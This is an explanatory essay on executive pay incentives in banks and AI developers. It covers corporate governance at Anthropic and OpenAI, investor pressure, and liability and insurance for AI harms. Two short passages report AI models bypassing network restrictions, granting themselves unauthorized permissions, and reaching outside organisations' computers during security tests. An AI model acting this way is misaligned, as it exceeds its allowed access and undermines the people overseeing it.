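In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested that assumption. They started with 98 large American banks, which together held $12.3 trillion of assets at the end of 2006, and found complete data on the chief executive's pay and holdings for 95.

They measured the tie to shareholders in two main ways. The first was how much a chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%; the median was about $0.5m. The second was the percentage of the bank the chief executive owned, with options weighted by how closely their value follows the share price. On this measure, the median chief executive gained $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained. An earlier study had put the figure at $4.36 for large American companies in 1996. The median chief executive's shares and options were worth $35.6m,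 about eight times a year's pay.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, earlier returns and the ratio of accounting value to market value. Banks whose chief executives had most at stake lost more, the opposite of what would be expected if close ties to shareholders had protected banks. Where the chief executive's dollar stake was nearly five times as large (one standard deviation on the study's logarithmic scale), share returns were 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' funds, was 10.5 points lower. The pattern remained when they left out investment banks.

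After allowing for other differences between banks, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks that gave their chief executives more options or larger cash bonuses did no worse, although both kinds of pay are commonly blamed.

The evidence that chief executives' share ownership failed to protect banks is stronger than any evidence that it harmed them. The percentage of a bank that its chief executive owned had no statistically significant relation to share returns, although the estimate also pointed towards harm. Earlier risk-taking could explain some of the relation between returns and the dollar value of the stake, because a bank that took risks successfully for years would have had a high share price by 2006, which would have made its chief executive's stake valuable. Because the study compares banks with one another, it cannot detect the effect of an incentive that nearly all of them shared.

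The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5m on their shares, with a median loss of about $5.1m. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during the period. The proportion of their older options with an exercise price above the market price rose from 12% at the end of 2006 to about 70% two years later. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for transactions that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. They concluded that the chief executives had probably taken risks they believed were good for shareholders, since anyone who saw the crisis coming would have sold.

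### What executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had already cashed out

The two largest stakes in the sample belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns ($1,062m) and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers ($911.5m). Both banks collapsed in 2008, and each man lost more than $900m compared with the peak value of his shares. Several commentators took these losses as proof that pay could not have encouraged recklessness.

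In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that these losses left out the money executives had already made. They added up what the top five executives at each bank had received from bonuses and share sales since 2000. The table gives their estimates in 2009 dollars.

| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327m | $164m |
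| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106m | $850m |
| Total cash | about $1.4bn | about $1.0bn |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |

The executives had therefore taken out far more than their holdings were worth at the start, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their investment. Bear Stearns had justified its 2006 bonuses partly by record earnings, but nobody had to repay those bonuses when the earnings proved illusory.

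The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives' large remaining shareholdings show they did not foresee the collapse, and that failure to recognise the risks may have driven their decisions. They disagree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz about whether the executives' large losses rule out bad incentives.

An executive can expect to gain from a risky strategy even if a collapse would cost him most of his wealth. Suppose the strategy adds $20m a year to what he can cash out, but carries a 10% chance each year of wiping out his remaining $100m stake. His expected loss is $10m a year, so on average he gains. He doesn't expect the collapse in any particular year, but he will be much poorer if it comes early.

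But a net gain over eight years does not show that recklessness paid. Shares in both banks roughly quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007, so an outside investor who sold as steadily as the executives would also have made money. We would need to know how much less the executives could have cashed out from a safer bank. Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two banks, both of which failed, and executives at the survivors may have sold just as much. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result on bonuses weakens the case further, although it covers bonuses for a single year, while Bebchuk's team counted eight years of bonuses and share sales.

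### Why shareholders may want risk

Both papers ask whether managers served their shareholders. A bank can also be dangerous because its managers serve shareholders well.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95. If it closed today, the creditors would receive 95 and the shareholders 5. The managers find a bet that is equally likely to win or lose 20. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put in but don't have to cover the bank's remaining debts.

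| | No bet | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 100 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Creditors receive | 95 | 95 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Shareholders receive | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |

The bet creates nothing on average. It raises the shareholders' expected stake from 5 to 12.5, and the creditors bear the cost of 7.5.

Shareholders would even accept a bet that loses money on average. If the bet had a 30% chance of winning, the bank's expected assets would fall to 92, but the expected value of the shareholders' stake would rise to 7.5. They gain on average from any bet of this size with more than a one-in-five chance of success.

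If a manager who owns 1% of the shares takes the even bet, the expected value of his stake rises from 0.05 to 0.125. Giving him more shares strengthens his reason to take it. Tying managers' pay to shareholders' returns therefore gives managers the shareholders' appetite for risk, which in a heavily indebted bank can be much larger than the public would want.

The temptation depends on how little the shareholders have to lose. If the same bank had debts of 80, the shareholders would start with 20, and the even bet would leave them with 40 or nothing. That averages 20, so they would gain nothing by gambling. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that lenders with more capital, meaning more shareholders' money relative to their risks, did better in the crisis. That fits the example, though it could also just mean that more capital absorbs more losses.

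Creditors who see the danger can demand higher interest or take their money elsewhere. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to do either, so part of the risk passes to the insurer and perhaps to taxpayers. Crawford, Ezzell and Miles found, in a study cited by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, that after deregulation the link between chief executives' pay and performance strengthened most at banks with less capital. They interpreted this as moral hazard created by deposit insurance.

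A real chief executive may be less eager to gamble than the arithmetic suggests, because so much of his own fortune is in the bank. The example therefore shows only what shareholders might want, and we cannot tell from the crisis data whether managers acted on that preference or sincerely misjudged the risks.

### Rewarding the work that can be measured

Pay also influences which parts of a job people do. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some with results that are easier for the employer to measure. When time spent on one task leaves less for the rest, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better to weaken the reward, or even to pay a flat salary.

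Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. An hour spent on new features is worth $200 to the company, and each of the first 15 hours spent on safety tests is worth $300. The company can count features but cannot tell how thorough the tests were. On a flat salary, she spends 25 hours on features and 15 on tests because she takes pride in both, producing $9,500 of value. The company then offers a generous bonus for each feature, and she drops the tests and spends all 40 hours on features. Her measured output rises by 60%, but the value of her work falls to $8,000.

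The result depends on her being willing to do useful work without a bonus and on the two tasks competing for her time. If better tests made features much quicker to build, a bonus for features could encourage testing too. When the tasks compete, Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving them to different people, so that the employer can strongly reward measurable work without harming the rest.

The American bank Wells Fargo set demanding sales targets for its branch staff, and its managers aimed for eight products per household. The bank could easily count new accounts, but it was harder to see whether customers wanted them, and staff opened some without permission. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed $185m in penalties. By then the bank's own review had identified about two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised, and the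 bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over this. It later raised its estimate of such accounts to as many as 3.5 million.

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will neglect customers' interests when pay depends on sales. At Wells Fargo, staff also faked sales. Both bonuses and fear of dismissal motivated them, so removing the bonuses alone might not have stopped the faking. Managers had their own reason to keep the sales targets, because they presented the number of products per customer to investors as a sign of the bank's strength.

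### Deferred pay, clawbacks and pay in the form of debt

Reformers have tried to defer part of executives' pay until years after the work, so the company can cancel it if the results are bad. A clawback goes further and requires an executive to return money already received.

Banks commonly deferred part of executives' pay before the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks paid about 40% of chief executives' annual bonuses in shares, which typically took several years to vest (become the executive's own). Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait five years to sell their share awards.

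The five-year wait had less effect than one might expect because executives received new awards every year. After the first five years, an old award became available each year and could be sold at that day's price. Executives at both banks cashed out shares or options in every year from 2000 to 2008, so they still had a reason to care about the current share price. Deferred shares also do not solve the problem of the indebted bank, since a manager who must hold shares for longer is still a shareholder.

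Evidence on later rules is more encouraging. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that banks covered by the British pay code of 2010 contributed less to risk across the financial system afterwards, and that more of their chief executives left. Regulators were also raising capital requirements in those years, so the effect of the pay rules is difficult to isolate. In a theoretical paper, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp found that requiring a moderate delay in pay could make managers more careful in some conditions, but that very strict deferral requirements would backfire because banks would adjust the rest of the contract.

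Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered about $69m in pay awarded to John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and about $67m awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. Even a clawback this large deters only executives who expect it, and the board acted after a public scandal.

Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' performance pay when accounting errors had inflated it. This rule would not recover pay from executives whose bank took a reckless gamble and reported it accurately. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) found that companies which had voluntarily adopted such rules, known as clawbacks, manipulated their accounts less but did more to meet profit targets by other means, such as cutting research. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict a similar shift.

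Paying managers partly in company debt offsets the incentive to take risks that comes from holding shares. This debt is usually a pension or deferred cash that the manager may lose if the company goes bankrupt. Jensen and Meckling raised the idea in 1976. If the manager in the earlier example holds 1% of the bank's debts as well as 1% of its shares, his stake is worth 1 without the even bet and 1 on average with it, so he has no reason to gamble. He would refuse the bet with a 30% chance of winning, because it would reduce his stake to 0.92 on average.

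In *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015), Bennett, Güntay and Unal found that banks whose chief executives held more debt relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis. Cautious banks may simply prefer to pay people this way, so the study does not prove that the debt caused the caution. Still, holdings of debt went with better performance and large holdings of shares did not, as the example of the indebted bank would lead us to expect. Of the remedies tried, paying executives partly in debt has the best match between theory and evidence, but it protects only creditors.

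### Paying AI executives and staff in shares

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has revealed how it pays its leaders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei received nearly $18m in 2025, including about $13.3m in shares and options. Most of the executives' target pay vests over time, with the stated aims of keeping them at the company and aligning their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Awards made in 2026 also carry the performance condition that the registration document for the share sale takes effect.

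Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Shares directly reward executives only for serving the stockholders' financial interests.

OpenAI also gives shares to staff well below executive level. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put average stock compensation at about $1.5m for each of roughly 4,000 employees. The company had also told staff that it would end the six-month wait before their shares began to vest.

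In the earlier worked example, the developer preferred basic care to high care because its expected cost was $30m with basic care and $60m with high care. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears $0.3m with basic care or $0.6m with high care, so he prefers basic care too. Doubling his shares doubles both amounts, so he still prefers basic care. Shares can therefore encourage him to be as careful as the company, but no more careful.

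Now suppose he would also forfeit some of his pay after an accident. High care lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so he prefers it if he would forfeit more than $30m. If he owned 2% of the company, the amount would have to exceed $60m. An executive can have this much pay to forfeit. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a Financial Express article, reports that the unvested options of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had a calculated value of about $134m at the end of 2025.

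Shareholders have little reason to adopt such a scheme, though, because high care costs them $30m more than it saves them. A board with duties to the public might adopt one, or a regulator could require it.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. An AI developer may have little debt, but if an accident costs more than the company can pay, people outside it can bear the loss as a bank's creditors would. Unlike creditors, they never agreed to lend the company money and receive no interest for the risk. Bank losses also appear in the accounts eventually, whereas harm from an AI system may be hard to trace to any one executive's decision. A rule that makes executives forfeit pay needs a triggering event, and somebody has to judge whether that event has happened.

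Holmström and Milgrom's problem applies more directly to AI companies. Managers can count users, revenue and product launches, but they cannot easily count the accidents that careful testing prevented. This is a reason to pay risk evaluators differently from the people who build products. OpenAI advertised its "Head of Preparedness" job, which concerns AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus shares. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, would pay evaluators without shares so that they would not profit from a launch they ought to oppose. One reader replied that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash. That is a fair point about a whole workforce, but a company that can train frontier models can surely afford to pay a small team of evaluators in cash.

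Anthropic applies this principle to the trust that elects most of its board. The trust's chair receives a fixed fee, according to the Financial Express, while the company's outside directors are due to receive $325,000 a year in shares on top of their cash fees.

Clear cases of frontier developers tying executives' pay to AI safety are hard to find, perhaps partly because private companies disclose so little about pay. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reviewed about 2,500 American companies' annual filings and found 58 that included AI in executives' incentives, but these incentives mainly concerned strategy and adopting the technology. The nearest precedent at a large AI company concerns cybersecurity. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual-performance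 part of senior leaders' bonuses for the coming year.

Safety bonuses can fail badly if they reward the wrong measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed eleven people in April 2010. It still gave its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall rate of recorded incidents was low. An AI company could make the same mistake by paying bonuses for reducing offensive chatbot replies, which are common and easy to count, when the main danger is a rare catastrophe.

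Penalties for reported incidents also give executives a reason to conceal them. A workable scheme would have to take much more from an executive who concealed a failure than from one who disclosed it promptly, and the company would need a way to find out which had happened.

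## Can a company's legal structure keep it committed to safety?

A board with duties to the public might insist on more care than shareholders would choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted legal structures that give their boards such duties and let a separate body choose directors.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Directors of an ordinary company can get into legal trouble by openly putting another aim ahead of shareholders' returns. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders wanted to protect the website's community spirit, so they made it harder for eBay, a minority shareholder, to gain control later. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court struck the measure down. Directors of a public benefit corporation face less of this risk because the law requires them to weigh other interests too.

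Anthropic, a Delaware company, gives its public purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight directors should give to such a purpose, to shareholders' returns or to the people the company affects. Directors comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make decisions that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

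In the earlier worked example, high care cost the developer $30m more than basic care but saved society $60m overall. Directors of a public benefit corporation may choose high care, but they may also choose basic care, since a reasonable person could give the shareholders' $30m a lot of weight. The duty therefore allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, $2m bought about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company was worth about $22bn. The listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue. But a shareholder who sued to make the company more cautious would pay for the lawsuit, while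 most of the benefit would go to other people. People harmed by an AI system cannot use this provision and must rely on ordinary liability law.

Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the report.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

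Because the law leaves directors so much freedom, it matters who appoints them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a single special share, which pays no dividends but lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). No voter, regulator or court chooses them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the company's mission but could also cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

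Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trustee seats at Anthropic were occupied in October 2026. The trustees were: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fairly describes the trustees' backgrounds, although people without technical training can still insist on hearing from those who have it.

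The trust acts only through the directors it elects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. The company's prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the directors and, if the directors did nothing, replace up to four of them. The new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, perhaps within days. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring such a release decision to go to the board.

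An empty board seat can also weaken the trust. One of the four directors it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules then in force. The trust had the right to a majority but had not used it.

### The founders' share

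Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. Their company, Founder LLC, holds one share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to cast that share's votes. If no majority agrees, Lichtenberg reports, the votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

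The founders' control starts to lapse if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as a structure that companies once used to resist hostile takeovers.

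The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would not reduce their control. Jensen and Meckling would have expected problems when managers keep control but bear less of the cost of their decisions. This could benefit the public, because a founder with less money at stake loses less by delaying a product. But each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20bn at the offer price, and would still have about $4bn at stake after giving away 80%. The founders would also be free to use their control for purposes other than safety.

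### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI first tried a stricter structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors.

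A profit cap reduces the reward for taking risks only when profits are near the cap. An investor who put in $10m would gain nothing from returns above $1bn, but would gain from each extra dollar below that, as an ordinary shareholder would. The board's control was therefore the more important safeguard.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors could not vote to reverse the decision. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire them. The dismissal also put in doubt a deal that would have let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86bn. Four days after his dismissal Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left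 the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. Employees and Microsoft had no vote on the matter, but the employees could leave, and Microsoft could withdraw the money and computers that helped make OpenAI valuable. A board in this position has to consider how much of the company would survive a dismissal, and a chief executive who knows this has less reason to fear the board.

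The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous release. An independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concern about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. The board gave staff little explanation, and employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them a failed safety test. Delaying one model would also have threatened their jobs and shares less than losing the chief executive.

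### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the limits on investors' profits ended. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business.

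Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no power this direct. State attorneys general oversee the assets of charities, so OpenAI would risk a dispute with California if it dropped the arrangement.

However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has its own interest in profits, because its 26% stake funds its charitable work. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he avoids the conflict of serving on both boards but not the one created by the foundation's stake.

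At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after receiving recommendations from an internal safety group. If the board's safety committee disagrees, it must overrule him. Its members have some reason to doubt that this would work, because the board fired Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

### What Anthropic told investors

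Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3bn, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as a record. The first trade was at $111.50.

A company selling shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors, and the risk section of Anthropic's ran to about 94 pages. The company wrote that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. It also gave no assurance that it would achieve that purpose. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) treats this disclaimer with some scorn. The disclaimer is less damning than it looks, because a company that promised investors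 success could be sued if it failed.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had bypassed restrictions on their network access and given themselves unauthorized permissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The company also warned that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident.

The prospectus also shows how much the business depends on new models. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals otherwise. In his reading, Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own because it thought slowing would work only if the whole industry did it.

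On the day of the listing, Amodei made a stronger promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can delay an unsafe model without slowing its work in general. But a rival or regulator could not tell from either statement when Anthropic would stop.

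### Will public shareholders press for speed?

Many people expect a stock-market listing to make a company less patient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and observes that he was not worried enough to delay going public.

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they can only apply pressure through the share price. A falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' pay. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, which gave them a new reason to watch the price.

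Anthropic's spending commitments probably matter more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put them at about $895bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96bn, or about $68bn a year at that rate. If the payments are spread evenly over the year, Anthropic would owe about $8bn during a six-week delay in releasing a new model, before that model earned any money.

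The listing also made such a delay easier to afford. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79bn from the sale of shares. Together these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, although far larger payments come later. Amodei's claim that the listing had strengthened the company's resolve is impossible to check.

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Public shareholders evidently did not prevent the delay. A harder test would be a long delay after the share price had fallen and a rival had taken some of Anthropic's customers.

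### Will investors demand safety controls?

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang predicts the opposite in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times. She argues that once ordinary people's savings and pensions depend on AI companies, investors will become a powerful group demanding safer practices, because accidents, lawsuits and investigations can destroy the value of their shares.

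The law gives investors some ways to hold a company to its commitments on safety. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Shareholders can also sue directors who fail to oversee a central risk. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed such a case against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case in 2021 for $237.5m, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft had killed 346 people.

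These cases give directors a reason to set up safety committees and read their reports. But both came after people had died, and insurers paid the Boeing settlement. Detailed warnings in a prospectus also make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them.

Zhang's argument is weaker on how much safety investors would want. In the worked example, an accident cost the developer $1bn, so basic care was the cheapest option for its shareholders. Better disclosure would help them see this more clearly, but it would not make them prefer high care. Disclosure helps most when shareholders have underestimated their own losses from an accident.

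Investors who own shares in many companies may want a developer to take more care. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and $4bn of the $9bn that outsiders would lose in an accident falls on other listed companies. The fund then bears 1% of a $5bn loss. This loss exceeds the example's $4bn threshold, so the fund would prefer high care. Large index funds are in roughly this position. They would still ignore harm that doesn't affect listed companies, and at Anthropic they could not outvote the founders. Zhang's remark that shareholders can hold managers accountable applies much better to a company whose shareholders can replace the board.

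On balance, the listing seems likely to improve Anthropic's records and reporting more than it changes how much risk the company accepts.

### Extending financial controls to AI safety

Zhang would extend to AI safety some of the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an approach that does not depend on investors being so public-spirited. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the routine checks that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. At many of these companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls. Chief executives must certify the company's financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

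An AI developer under similar rules would first list its critical safety controls. One might require two people to confirm that a test environment has no internet connection before an AI agent runs in it. Managers would check whether staff had followed the rule, an outside auditor would test a sample of cases, and the company would disclose any serious weakness to investors and regulators.

In four incidents during security tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Investigations traced the incidents to misunderstandings between Anthropic and its testing partner, and to test environments that were not set up and secured properly. An auditor could have found such faults without knowing how the models think.

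Auditing whether a model has the right goals would be much harder. An accountant can compare a company's reported cash with its bank statements, but there is no equivalent record of a model's goals. A company could pass every check on its procedures and still train a dangerous model. The rules would also not apply to developers that stay private, unless Congress wrote them to cover all frontier developers.

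### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that resembles part of Zhang's proposal. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

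The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. Congress did not enact it and no agency issued it as a regulation, so a company faces no legal penalty for appointing a weak committee or ignoring its auditor. The president's displeasure could still be costly to companies that want government contracts, but that depends on what he wants.

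The accord could gain some legal effect indirectly. If a listed company falsely tells investors that it follows the accord, the investors may be able to sue. This gives the company a reason to describe its compliance accurately, or to say very little about it.

### Who could remove these safeguards?

Before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, according to loops. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Under the new structure, Mowshowitz reports, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, and each employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

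Employees would therefore be an important check on the founders, especially those who joined because of the company's safety practices. But in 2023, employees at OpenAI sided with the chief executive against the board.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | Likely cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the company's charter demands more | Damage to reputation, and perhaps a fight with the trust or foundation that chooses directors |
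| The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board | The founders and employees together | An open dispute with the trustees, and the loss of some staff |
| The founders' control of Anthropic | The founders, by leaving or giving it up | Their own influence over the company |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control, and its committee's power to halt releases | OpenAI and the foundation, if California did not object | New negotiations with the attorney general, or a lawsuit |
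| Sarbanes-Oxley-style rules, if enacted | Congress; a single company might escape by leaving the stock market | A public vote for Congress; easy access to capital for the company |
| The White House accord | Any company that signed it | Criticism, and possibly the president's anger |

The people in charge of a safeguard can also leave it unused, which is much easier than removing it. OpenAI's committee could approve every model without amending any documents, and Anthropic's trustees could re-elect directors who never question a release. Neither group would have to explain its decisions, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the models were safe or the overseers were too timid to object.

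## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the harm they risk?

The people in charge of a company's internal safeguards can leave them unused, but anyone the company harms can sue without its directors' approval. Damages also make the company that caused an accident bear part of the loss to society.

In the earlier example, an accident cost society $10bn and the developer only $1bn, so the developer chose basic care. If the developer had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would bear the full $10bn and choose high care, which is also the better choice for society.

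### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial in favour of suing AI companies, gives the example of a pet tiger whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained and guarded it. American law applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, and to selling products with manufacturing defects. The editorial cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers also applied it to early aviation.

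The table gives the developer's expected cost under each rule. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard still bears its own $1bn loss but owes nothing for the other $9bn.

| Level of care | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires high care | Negligence, if the court requires only basic care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400m | $400m | $400m |
| Basic | $210m | $210m | $30m |
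| High | $150m | $60m | $60m |

A negligence rule leads developers to take high care only if the court knows to require it. That is hard when AI developers have few settled practices for the court to compare. A judge may also see that a developer ran a safety test but not be able to tell how thorough it was.

The two rules also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100m before the cost of care and accidents. Under negligence with a high standard, the developer would gain $40m by releasing the model. Under strict liability it would lose $50m, so it would hold the model back. That is the right decision if the $100m is all the good the release would do. But if customers would gain another $200m beyond what they pay, society would be better off with the release, and strict liability would prevent it.

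### When a company cannot pay

Liability stops working as a deterrent when a company owes more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the developer's assets are worth $1bn, an award of $10bn or $100bn costs it only $1bn. Its expected cost remains $30m with basic care and $60m with high care, so it stays at basic care however large the award.

Compulsory insurance can change this. Suppose a law limits the developer's liability to $5bn and requires it to insure the whole amount. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $100m with basic care (2% of $5bn) and $50m with high care (1% of $5bn). Adding the cost of care brings the total to $110m with basic care and $100m with high care, so the developer switches to high care. The final column shows what would happen if the insurer charged everyone $100m.

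| Level of care | No insurance, $1bn of assets | $5bn of cover, priced to the care taken | $5bn of cover, flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | $200m | $100m |
| Basic | $30m | $110m | $110m |
| High | $60m | $100m | $150m |

With a flat premium, the developer takes no care at all, because care no longer saves it any money. This is the simplest form of moral hazard, and the result is worse than having no insurance.

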